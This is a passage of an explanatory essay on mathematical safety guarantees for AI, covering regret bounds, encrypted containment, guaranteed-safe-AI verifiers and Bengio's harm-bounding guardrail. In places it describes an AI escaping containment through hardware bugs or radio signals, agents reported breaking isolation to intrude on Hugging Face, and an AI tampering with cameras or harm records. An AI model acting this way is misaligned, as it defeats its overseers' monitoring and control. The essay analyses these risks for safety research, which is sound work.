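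Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail if deployment differs from training, and they leave changing environments, such as live online tools, to future work. They also prove a bound for a new setting, provided the developer has labelled examples from it. This is useful for a model that moves from one kind of coding task to another, but not for Kosoy's scenario, in which AI agents behave well until they run the economy and no longer need anyone's approval. Developers can't collect examples of the agents' behaviour in that situation before it arises. A bound could correctly guarantee good behaviour on the training distribution even if the agents later behaved quite differently.

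### Effects outside the intended output

Even a regret bound that holds in every situation covers only what a system sends through its intended output, such as text on a screen. A program on a physical computer can have other effects. Byrnes mentions that it could exploit an operating system bug to reach the internet, or manipulate memory circuits so that they send radio signals. The theorem's list of possible actions doesn't include these, so the theorem doesn't limit the harm they do.

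In 2018 Kosoy suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy version, someone hides 3 and 5 by adding the secret numbers 40 and 70. A stranger can add 43 and 75 to get 118 without learning either original number, and the owner then subtracts 110 to get 8. Real methods also support multiplication, which together with addition is enough to run any program for a fixed number of steps.

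Under this encryption, the hardware holds only data that looks random to anyone without the key. The AI can't control the physical bits its calculations produce, so it can't use them to exploit a weakness in the computer or send a radio message. The people with the key still decrypt its intended output, so the regret bound has to make that output safe.

Kosoy's argument holds only if the encryption can withstand attacks by quantum computers and the laws of physics don't let the AI, from inside, reach anything more powerful than a quantum computer. The designers would also have to generate the key securely and keep it well away from the AI's hardware.

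The main drawback is that current methods slow down ordinary programs by a factor of thousands or more. With a slowdown of 10,000, an hour of computing would take more than a year. Kosoy recognized that this could leave an aligned AI unable to compete with unaligned ones. She thought the slowdown might be tolerable if computers were far more powerful than the AI needed by the time it was built, or if a government project had a budget large enough to keep it well ahead of its rivals.

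Kosoy's alternative was to model the software, the hardware and their immediate surroundings in detail, then prove that the AI can't break its own software from within and that very little information can escape by other routes. She expected some leakage to be unavoidable. Someone would then have to show that a hostile agent inside the system could not do much with such a narrow channel, and she said she did not know what physical assumptions that would require.

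Developers normally rely on simpler forms of isolation, such as restricting network access. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had communicated with one another and broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Encrypting the computation would not help if developers *give* an agent internet access for its work, because everything it does online is then part of its intended output, which a theorem has to cover.

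### What cryptographers learned from their own proofs

Kosoy takes cryptography as a model for alignment theory, and cryptographers have had decades to find out how proofs fail in practice. WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s, is a clear case. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router, and the two agree on a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this "handshake" keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on it:

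1. The device receives the third message, installs the key and sends the fourth message.
2. An attacker within radio range blocks the fourth message, so the router sends the third one again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter.
4. The device encrypts each packet with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the counter, so it now uses the same streams again.

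Reusing a stream is dangerous because the device encrypts a message by flipping its bits wherever the stream has a 1. Suppose the stream is 1100. The message 0101 becomes 1001, and the message 0011 becomes 1111. An attacker who knows the first message can compare it with 1001 to recover the stream, then use the stream to read the second message.

The attacker never learns the key, so the 2005 theorem is still true. Its model left out when a device installs the key and what then happens to the counter. Manufacturers fixed the problem with software updates. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues used a model that included key installation and the counters to prove that the patched protocol resists attacks of this kind.

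Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes began criticizing "provable security" in 2004. They thought the word "proof" gave people too much confidence, and preferred "argument". Some proofs were wrong. The security proof for a well-known encryption method from 1994 had a gap that nobody noticed until 2001, although other cryptographers then found a valid proof for the version in common use. Other proofs were correct but vacuous in practice. When Koblitz and Menezes put a recommended key size into the theorem for one random number generator, it guaranteed security only against attackers who computed for much less than a single step. They also complained that the models often ignored attacks on the physical device, such as measuring how long it takes to decrypt a message.

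Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of modern theoretical cryptography, replied in 2006 that their criticism rested on misconceptions about the field, and he defended its reliance on rigorous definitions and proofs. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell accept in their textbook that a proof doesn't guarantee security in the real world. They value a proof partly because it narrows the search for weaknesses, since an attack on a scheme with a correct proof must either break one of the stated assumptions or do something the definition doesn't cover.

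WPA2 fits this defence quite well. The proof correctly ruled out attacks that reveal the key, and Vanhoef and Piessens found an attack in a part of the system the model had omitted. Researchers could then extend the model and prove more. But the process took twelve years and depended on outsiders who were free to attack the protocol and manufacturers who could still update the devices. If Kosoy is right that developers may get only one try with a sufficiently powerful AI, they would have to find such an omission before the AI did.

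## Worst-case, average-case and typical-case guarantees

Cryptographers design for the cleverest attacker their assumptions allow, although most messages never attract one. Whether alignment theorists should be equally demanding depends on what they want protection from. People in this debate use "worst case" for at least four things:

1. The worst environment in a class. A frequentist regret bound must hold there too, however unlikely that environment is.
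2. The worst input. A judge of AI responses can have a low average error and still approve the one response that does serious harm.
3. The worst choice an adversary could make after studying the system.
4. The worst way that training could turn out, given that nobody can predict exactly what a neural network will learn.

*An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses the phrase differently again, for efforts to prevent particularly bad outcomes.

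Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, thinks people often confuse the risk from an adversary with the risk from training. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), he imagines ten smart people checking the actions that an unaligned AI proposes. The AI will look for a harmful action that they miss, so blocking most such actions achieves little. But training doesn't search for an unaligned AI. If half of the models that training might find are aligned, developers have a 50% chance of getting one. A misaligned model that could pass every test is therefore dangerous only to the extent that training is likely to find it.

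Shlegeris accepts other reasons for assuming the worst. A method that works under pessimistic assumptions also works in easier situations, which is why cryptographers assume that someone reads every message. A comment on Shlegeris's post adds that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than realistic cases.

In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) applies worst-case reasoning to training. He looks for a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. He alternates between proposing methods and looking for such stories. In one method, an AI predicts what its cameras will show after each plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. In Christiano's story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do and finds a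 plan that tampers with the cameras. He does not know whether this would happen, but he can't rule it out, so he looks for another method.

He also discards stories that turn out to be impossible. In one, an AI simulated the world atom by atom, but the computer running the simulation would have been part of that world.

Christiano does not expect a proof of safety. The best result he foresees is a convincing argument and several years in which people look for a plausible failure and don't find one. A commenter contrasted this with "typical-case" alignment, where developers try hard to think of failures and are satisfied if failure does not seem the most likely outcome.

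Kosoy's theorems cover a class of environments she has defined, whereas Christiano's term "plausible story" has no definition. Christiano replies that cryptography also began with stories about how someone might learn a secret, and that definitions such as semantic security came later. His approach can address questions that nobody can yet state mathematically, such as how networks generalize. A story can reasonably guide the choice of what to work on next, but it shows only that a failure is possible, not how likely a particular method is to fail.

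### Why require a guarantee in every environment

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives three arguments for frequentist guarantees. The first is that people live in only one universe, and an agent that does well on average over many possible universes might do badly in this one.

The second comes from what it means to learn. Kosoy says an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact. An agent that learns which hypothesis is true therefore approaches the best behaviour for that hypothesis, which is what a frequentist guarantee establishes. Such a guarantee also shows how much data the agent needs. Designers who expect an AI to learn human values have to know whether it can get enough information in a practical amount of time.

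Her third argument is that humans succeed in environments very different from the one they evolved in. She takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some general guarantee of good performance, although a prior that happens to suit this universe could also explain it.

In the discussion of Kosoy's 2018 essay, the critic who raised the example of nuclear war preferred an agent with a good fixed prior, even without a guarantee that it would do well across a broad class. He agreed that such a prior is hard to specify and that learning theory might help people choose one, but he did not expect learning theory to produce an algorithm that anyone should trust with big decisions.

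Kosoy answered that fear of unlikely dangers can paralyse a Bayesian agent, and that rationality seems to include some optimism. The scientists who first experimented with electricity and chemical reactions did not know enough physics to rule out destroying the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. The critic objected to building optimism into the prior. He wanted an agent to expect safety for specific reasons it knows about, not because it assumes the world is safe.

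Bayesian and frequentist guarantees both depend on a judgement about the world. A Bayesian guarantee is informative about our universe if the prior gives it substantial weight, so the argument from a single universe is a reason to want a good prior rather than an objection to Bayesian guarantees in general. For a frequentist guarantee, the theorist has to choose a class of environments that includes our universe and leaves out environments in which no agent can learn. The advantage is that the theorist does not have to say how likely each environment is.

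### The password example

Choosing a class is difficult even if theorists exclude traps. In Kosoy's password example, the agent types one bit at a time. After n bits, a correct password admits the agent to a rewarding state, where it can stay. A wrong one only clears the screen and returns the agent to the start, so the example has no traps.

This environment is simple by two natural measures. Its description length, the length of the shortest program that specifies it, is about n bits plus a fixed amount for the terminal. Its diameter, the most steps that someone who knows the environment needs to get from any state to any other, is about 2n. But each wrong attempt rules out only one of 2^n passwords. With 30 bits, there are about a billion possible passwords, and the agent needs about half a billion attempts on average.

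Theorists might hope for a regret bound that grows polynomially with description length and diameter, and more slowly than time. Kosoy notes that in bandit problems regret grows only with the square root of the amount of information to be learned. As an example, take the bound

description length × diameter × √T.

With a 30-bit password and a billion steps, the bound is about 30 × 60 × 31,600, or 57 million, ignoring the fixed length of the terminal's description. An attempt takes 31 steps, so in a billion steps the agent can try about 32 million passwords, or 3% of them. Someone who knew the password would collect the reward almost the whole time. If the reward is 1 per step, the agent's expected regret is about 985 million, far above the bound. A higher power of n could cover this case, but 2^n eventually exceeds any polynomial, so a long enough password would violate that bound too.

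Now suppose the terminal clears the screen at the *first* wrong bit. The agent then learns a bit from every failure and gets in after at most 30 of them. The description length and diameter have hardly changed, so neither measures how much the agent can learn from an attempt.

Nobody considers a person unintelligent for failing to guess a password, so a useful theory needs either a class of environments that don't require such guesses or another measure of how hard an environment is to learn.

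### The effective horizon

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for such a measure by comparing theoretical bounds with the results of deep reinforcement learning. They collected 155 environments without randomness: 67 from Atari games, 55 from a set of computer-generated game levels, and 33 simple grid worlds. To calculate the bounds exactly, they listed every state in each environment, in some cases tens of millions. They trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

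Worst-case theory predicts much less success. With A actions and T steps, there are A^T possible sequences of actions. In the worst environment only one of them earns a reward, as with the password, and a learner may have to try about half of them to have an even chance of finding it. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, trying half of the sequences would take about 10^25 steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

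Laidlaw and colleagues found a reason why real environments are easier. In about two-thirds of the environments they studied, the action with the highest average reward when the agent acts at random afterwards is also the best action when the agent plays perfectly afterwards. This was true of 80 of the 95 environments that PPO solved, but only 24 of the 60 that it didn't.

They turned this observation into a simple algorithm:

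1. Try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the end. Do this m times and average the total reward.
3. Adopt the first action of the best sequence, then repeat the procedure for the next step.

This takes T² × A^k × m steps in total. With the best choice of k and m, that total equals T² × A^H, where H is the effective horizon. H is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to plan exhaustively, plus an allowance for the number of random trials. In the Freeway example, H is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps. This is still over a hundred times what PPO and DQN needed, but far below 10^25.

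The effective horizon H doesn't help with the password, because it is about as long as the password itself. An agent that types the remaining bits at random does better if the first bit is correct, but even then it gets in only about once in half a billion tries. It would need a huge number of trials to notice the difference.

The table shows how well five bounds matched the number of steps the algorithms needed. A correlation of 1 would mean that a bound ranked the environments in exactly the right order of difficulty. The last column gives the median factor by which each bound differed from PPO's result.

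| What the bound depends on | Correlation with PPO | Correlation with DQN | Typical error for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible action sequences (worst case) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion times |
| Time for random actions to try everything | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million times |
| Number of states and actions, for a learner that explores strategically | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 times |
| How far ahead the agent must consider rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 times |
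| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 times |

PPO's results had a correlation of 0.77 with DQN's, so the effective horizon predicted each algorithm's results about as well as the other algorithm's results did. The comparison somewhat favours the effective horizon, because Laidlaw and colleagues discovered the pattern behind it in the same 155 environments. Developers also can't easily calculate it without a complete list of states, which they rarely have.

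In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) later tested the idea in versions of the 155 environments where each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. Since the agent might never see the same state twice, they used a neural network to estimate the averages. Their new algorithm solved 69 environments, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85% of those that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed to solve. Their proof assumes that the network generalizes well to new examples from the same distribution. This is reasonable, but they support it with experience rather than a theorem about trained networks.

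The bound still covers the worst case among all environments with a given effective horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues made it more realistic by classifying environments better, and Kosoy's programme could address the password example in the same way. But the effective horizon predicts only how quickly an algorithm learns to maximize reward. It does not limit the harm done along the way, and an agent that explores at random is especially likely to enter traps.

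### Smoothed analysis

Algorithm researchers had to explain a similar gap between theory and practice with the simplex method. George Dantzig invented it in 1947 to solve linear programs, such as finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The possible solutions form a shape with many corners, and the method moves from corner to corner, normally improving the solution each time. It is usually fast, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a distorted cube on which a standard version of the method visits every corner, about 10^15 of them in 50 dimensions.

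Other researchers proved that versions of the simplex method are fast on average for random problems, but this was only a partial explanation because the problems companies want to solve don't look random. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a compromise between worst-case and average-case analysis, called smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses the problem, and the theorist adds a little random noise to its numbers and averages the running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, this average grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the inverse of the noise level. The problems that make the method very slow are so isolated that a small random change almost always produces a faster one. Real data usually contain small errors, so this is a good explanation of the method's success.

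Smoothed analysis is a useful precedent for alignment theorists, but adding noise would not help with the password, because changing a few bits produces another password equally hard to guess. The password example is also a problem for average-case guarantees.

Noise also gives little protection against an adversary who can choose after seeing it. An AI that searches for the highest-rated plan can have the same effect without hostile intent. In the earlier example of 10,000 plans, the single catastrophic plan was as isolated as a slow linear program, but the maximizer chose it every time. To reduce that risk, designers would have to add randomness to the choice of plan, as a quantilizer does.

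### What lower bounds add

Klee and Minty's cube is hard for one particular algorithm, and a better algorithm might solve it quickly, but the password problem is hard for every learner. Once researchers have proved this about a problem, they know to change the problem or the requirement instead of looking for a cleverer algorithm.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, looks for limits on how efficiently people and AI systems can reach agreement. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each assigning a value between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a task. The agents begin with different beliefs and private information. They exchange messages until, for every objective, their expected values differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the basic version, the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

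For two agents and one objective, Nayebi proves that a number of messages of order

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

is enough, where D is the number of possible states. A task with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, so Nayebi considers this impractical. But it is an upper bound, and it leaves open whether a better method would need far fewer messages. If the agents start with the same prior, an earlier result by Scott Aaronson gives a bound that does not depend on D at all.

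Nayebi proves that for some problems, any method needs at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits of communication. In the example behind the proof, each agent has a private random number, and the objective depends on the total. To agree on the total, agents must share information about their numbers. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, two agents need at least six bits per objective. Nayebi then adds up the required bits over all pairs of the N agents and all M objectives.

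Adding up the pairs appears to overstate the communication needed. With 100 agents, the 4,950 pairs would use almost 30,000 bits at six bits each. But 99 of the agents could each send a rounded number to the remaining one, which could then send a rounded total back to each of them. At 14 bits per message, this takes fewer than 3,000 bits and is accurate enough. In this example, the number of bits therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of agents, N, and not as N².

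The growth with M does not have this problem, because every objective in the example comes with new private numbers. Still, two agents with a million objectives would need only about six million bits, which is less than a megabyte. The lower bound is a serious obstacle only if the number of unrelated objectives is astronomically large. Nayebi advises choosing objectives carefully and narrowing the range of tasks. In a talk about the paper, Nayebi also reports that agents with limited computing power could need more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. This too describes the methods known so far and does not rule out faster ones.

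Nayebi's working principle is that people should avoid in practice whatever is already inefficient for ideal agents. This is sensible for lower bounds, since less capable agents are unlikely to do better on the same problem. Different priors would not make the task easier either, because the agents in the hard example already share a prior. The upper bounds are more fragile because they assume that the agents know what information the others started with and interpret every message correctly. Without these assumptions, the agents are not guaranteed to ever agree.

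The lower bound doesn't apply if the problem is different. Real objectives often overlap, so agreement on one can settle many others. Many tasks also don't require close agreement, as Nayebi acknowledges by contrasting making a sandwich with running a nuclear power plant. An AI that defers to a person may need even less agreement. A cleaning robot that finds papers on a desk can ask whether to keep them, and a truthful answer is enough, even if the robot and its user disagree about almost everything else.

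## Proofs against a specification and bounds on the probability of harm

Most of the guarantees discussed so far describe how well an agent learns or decides, so theorists must prove something about the agent itself. Two other programmes let developers build the agent however they like and then check what it proposes to do. The first requires a proof that the effects will be acceptable, and the second requires an upper limit on the probability of harm.

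### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for instance that the probability of an accident stays below some limit. A verifier establishes that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

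For example, suppose an AI system controls the drain of a 100-litre tank that must never overflow. According to the world model, at most 5 litres flow in each minute, and the open drain removes at least 6. The tank starts with 50 litres, and the controller opens the drain for a minute whenever the level is above 80. The certificate is the number 85, and the verifier checks three statements:

1. The starting level is at most 85.
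2. A tank with at most 85 litres has not overflowed.
3. If the level is at most 85 now, it will be at most 85 a minute from now.

The third statement is true because a level of 80 or less can rise by at most 5, and a level above 80 falls. Together the statements prove that the tank never overflows. The controller could be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can prove that it opens the drain at every level above 80.

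A certificate can also bound the probability of harm. Suppose a score is never negative, never rises on average from one step to the next, and is at least 1 whenever harm occurs. If the score starts at 0.01, the probability that harm ever occurs is at most 1%. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1, never borrows and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 1% chance of ever having £100.

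Finding a certificate can be very hard, but checking one is much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues say a program of a few hundred lines, written by people, can check a formal proof, so an untrusted AI system could search for one. People still have to trust the checking program, the specification and the world model, and they have to know that the real tank is the one the proof describes.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

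| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
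| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomized tests from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical rules, with neural networks to recognize some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
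| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. The tank has a level 10 verifier but only a level 3 specification, and a high level in one part does not make up for a low level in another. Similarly, a level 10 proof that relies on a level 1 simulator is no more reliable about the real world than the simulator.

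### When the world model is wrong

If heavy rain raises the inflow to 7 litres a minute and the drain removes only 6, the tank gains a litre a minute and eventually overflows. The proof still holds for the model but no longer guarantees anything about this tank.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for such errors if someone can estimate how likely they are. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, a system that meets its specification in the model has at least a (1 − ε)^n probability of meeting it in the real world. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The formula needs a reliable estimate of ε, which the proof does not supply.

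They therefore want developers to monitor a running system for signs that its world model is inaccurate. If such signs appear, a backup system would take over, because simply disabling the controller could be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. Developers could also certify a system for a limited period and verify it again before it continues. In the tank example, a meter could close the inlet valve when the inflow exceeds 5 litres a minute. Such measures help only if the error can be detected before the harm occurs and the backup does not depend on the same false assumption.

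### Whether anyone can model the physical world

Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on these ideas, replies to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considers Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) one of the two most substantive critiques. Dickson argues that nobody will soon obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world.

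One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that internal bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. He cites estimates that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

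Biology is even harder to simulate. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. Dickson says that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. It would also require data on the body's initial state. Google scientists collected 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about a million times as much.

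A commenter replied that the actual proposals are narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. The proof might need to cover only the machine and the software that compares each order with a list, so nobody would have to simulate a body. This is a good answer for known pathogens. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a conservative limit. Dickson's objection applies to that proposal, because the verification would require a model of how unfamiliar molecules cause disease.

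Dickson also says these researchers hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the same British programme as Ammann, replied that a specification can allow a small probability of harm. This corrects Dickson's description of the goal, but calculating that probability still requires a model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker needs just one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to rule out every harmful outcome, and the AI's own model might be in a form that people cannot audit. They further argue that *every* approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage,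 but the beliefs could still be false.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, much as Kosoy's hypotheses leave part of the world unspecified. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology. If the set includes every reaction a person might have to a message, some of those reactions will be harmful, so the verifier can approve almost nothing. Somebody would have to justify leaving any reaction out.

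Dickson's last objection would apply even to a perfect model. A customer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesizer cannot easily tell whether their machine matches the one in the proof, down to the wiring. With a chatbot on the internet, the customer cannot inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would have to come with intensive and continuous physical inspections.

### ARIA's change of plan

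The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple designed and first directed. In 2024 the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

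In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the plan that would have developed specialized AI systems for this work and moved £18 million from it to software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

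The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes, but earlier projects of that kind are continuing to their scheduled end. ARIA opened another call in September 2026 and expects to fund a small number of projects from it. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

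Cybersecurity suits formal proof because code is already a mathematical object. The world model can consist mostly of assumptions about the inputs, the hardware and what an attacker can do. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which verified components, such as the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to take too much expert labour for large systems, but AI could reduce the labour needed. A proof is also harder to cheat on than a set of tests because it has to cover every case.

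Critics mostly accept this use of formal methods. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. A verified firewall can stop a hostile AI from breaking into a power station, for example, but it doesn't show whether the AI's advice to the station's engineers is safe.

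Dickson expected AI to help more with finding proofs than with modelling the world, and ARIA's plans partly reflect this problem. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding tools that help people examine the specs and assumptions, for instance by finding hidden assumptions and counterexamples. She also says that how to show an outsider that a proof is about the system they are using is an open problem.

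### Using the most cautious plausible theory

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow developers to use many possible world models when nobody knows which one is right. For this case, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm. It proposes a guardrail that calculates this bound and blocks the action if it is too high.

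Suppose the guardrail is considering four theories about the world:

| Theory | Probability given the data so far | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is about 3.8%. If C is true, the real risk is 20%, so a guardrail that relied on the average would badly underestimate it. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest prediction among the theories that are plausible enough. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps A and B, and the limit is 1%. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C, and the limit is 20%. With α = 0.01, it keeps all four, and the limit is 90%.

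The theorem says how small α has to be. For any δ, if

α < δ × the prior weight of the true theory,

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the guardrail's limit, for any action at any time.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the example of the gambler with £1. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 1%, and consider 1 divided by its current probability, which starts at 100. Bengio and colleagues show that this number never rises on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever reaches 2,000 is at most 100/2,000, or 5%. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that the true theory's probability stays above 1/2,000. If it does, and α is below 1/2,000, the guardrail keeps the true theory, so the highest prediction it uses is at least as high as the true theory's.

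Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses a similar rule to choose its own actions. This guardrail, however, can check the actions of any agent, even one that learns poorly or has bad intentions.

The theorem makes three main assumptions. The true theory must be on a countable list and have a positive prior weight. The guardrail must calculate the probabilities exactly. And each theory must predict whether harm will occur, which requires some definition of harm or data about it. The data need not be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent data from a fixed distribution. This bound uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, but it holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

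The theorem does not limit how cautious the guardrail can be. Setting α = 0.05 with δ = 10% would be justified only if the true theory had a prior weight above 50%. If its prior weight is one in a million, α must be below one in ten million, which lets many improbable theories block an action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions no matter how much data the guardrail has.

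### The exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a game with ten slot machines. Each machine had a known list of ten features, each present or absent, and a hidden list determined which features paid. The 1,024 possible hidden lists were equally likely. Each payout was the number of paying features the machine had, plus random noise. If a payout exceeded a threshold near the best machine's typical average, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the machines with the highest average payouts were also the most likely to explode. Each game lasted at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games.

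With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every pull, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, because the guardrail rarely blocked anything. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions if it permitted pulls with a risk of up to 10%, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

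The true theory had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. With much larger values of α, the limit was still at or above the true risk more often than the theorem required, but mainly for the safer actions. For pulls with a true risk of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when α was large.

The experiment illustrates the trade-off well but is weak evidence that the cautious rule is better than averaging. Each hidden list came from the same distribution as the prior, which is ideal for averaging. The experiment also did not test what happens when the true theory is missing from the list.

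### What the bound covers if the theories are wrong

If no theory on the list is true, the theorem guarantees nothing. With independent data, the guardrail would then come to favour whichever theory predicted the data best overall. That theory could still be badly wrong about a rare disaster, because the disaster would hardly affect its overall accuracy. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to use theories that explain only part of the data, so that no theory has to describe the whole world.

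Records of harm can also be wrong. Suppose one theory predicts when harm *occurs* and another predicts when it is *recorded*. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no data can favour either. If an agent tampers with the records, the new data favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the records first fail, so it could block the first attempt at tampering, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm. The argument no longer applies after a successful attempt.

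Users of such a guardrail have to trust whoever chose the prior and the data about harm. They also have to trust the program that estimates the probabilities, because calculating them exactly is usually infeasible. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them, but recognize that an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors, as the maximizer with 10,000 plans exploited the error in its reward model.

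### Scientist AI

A neural network that estimates risks might also develop its own goals and deliberately hide a danger. Bengio's more recent work tries to rule this out. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI systems intended to be safe by design. In *Introducing LawZero*, he questions whether developers should keep imitating human intelligence, with its capacity for deception, as AI approaches or exceeds human abilities. He proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. It is intended partly as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's actions would cause harm and blocks those that might.

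In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about this research, Bengio says that people could ask such a system what it believes to be true rather than what a person would say. The system might withhold knowledge, but it would not lie, so people could trust it when it expressed high confidence. A guardrail would then have to block any action the system was not confident was safe, which could make the agent much less useful.

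Bengio also argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. But accurate predictors are presumably also a tiny share, and training is designed to find them. The argument therefore needs to show that goals are rare among the accurate predictors that training tends to reach. Byrnes, who thinks very capable learners have to be goal-directed, would probably expect goals to be common among them.

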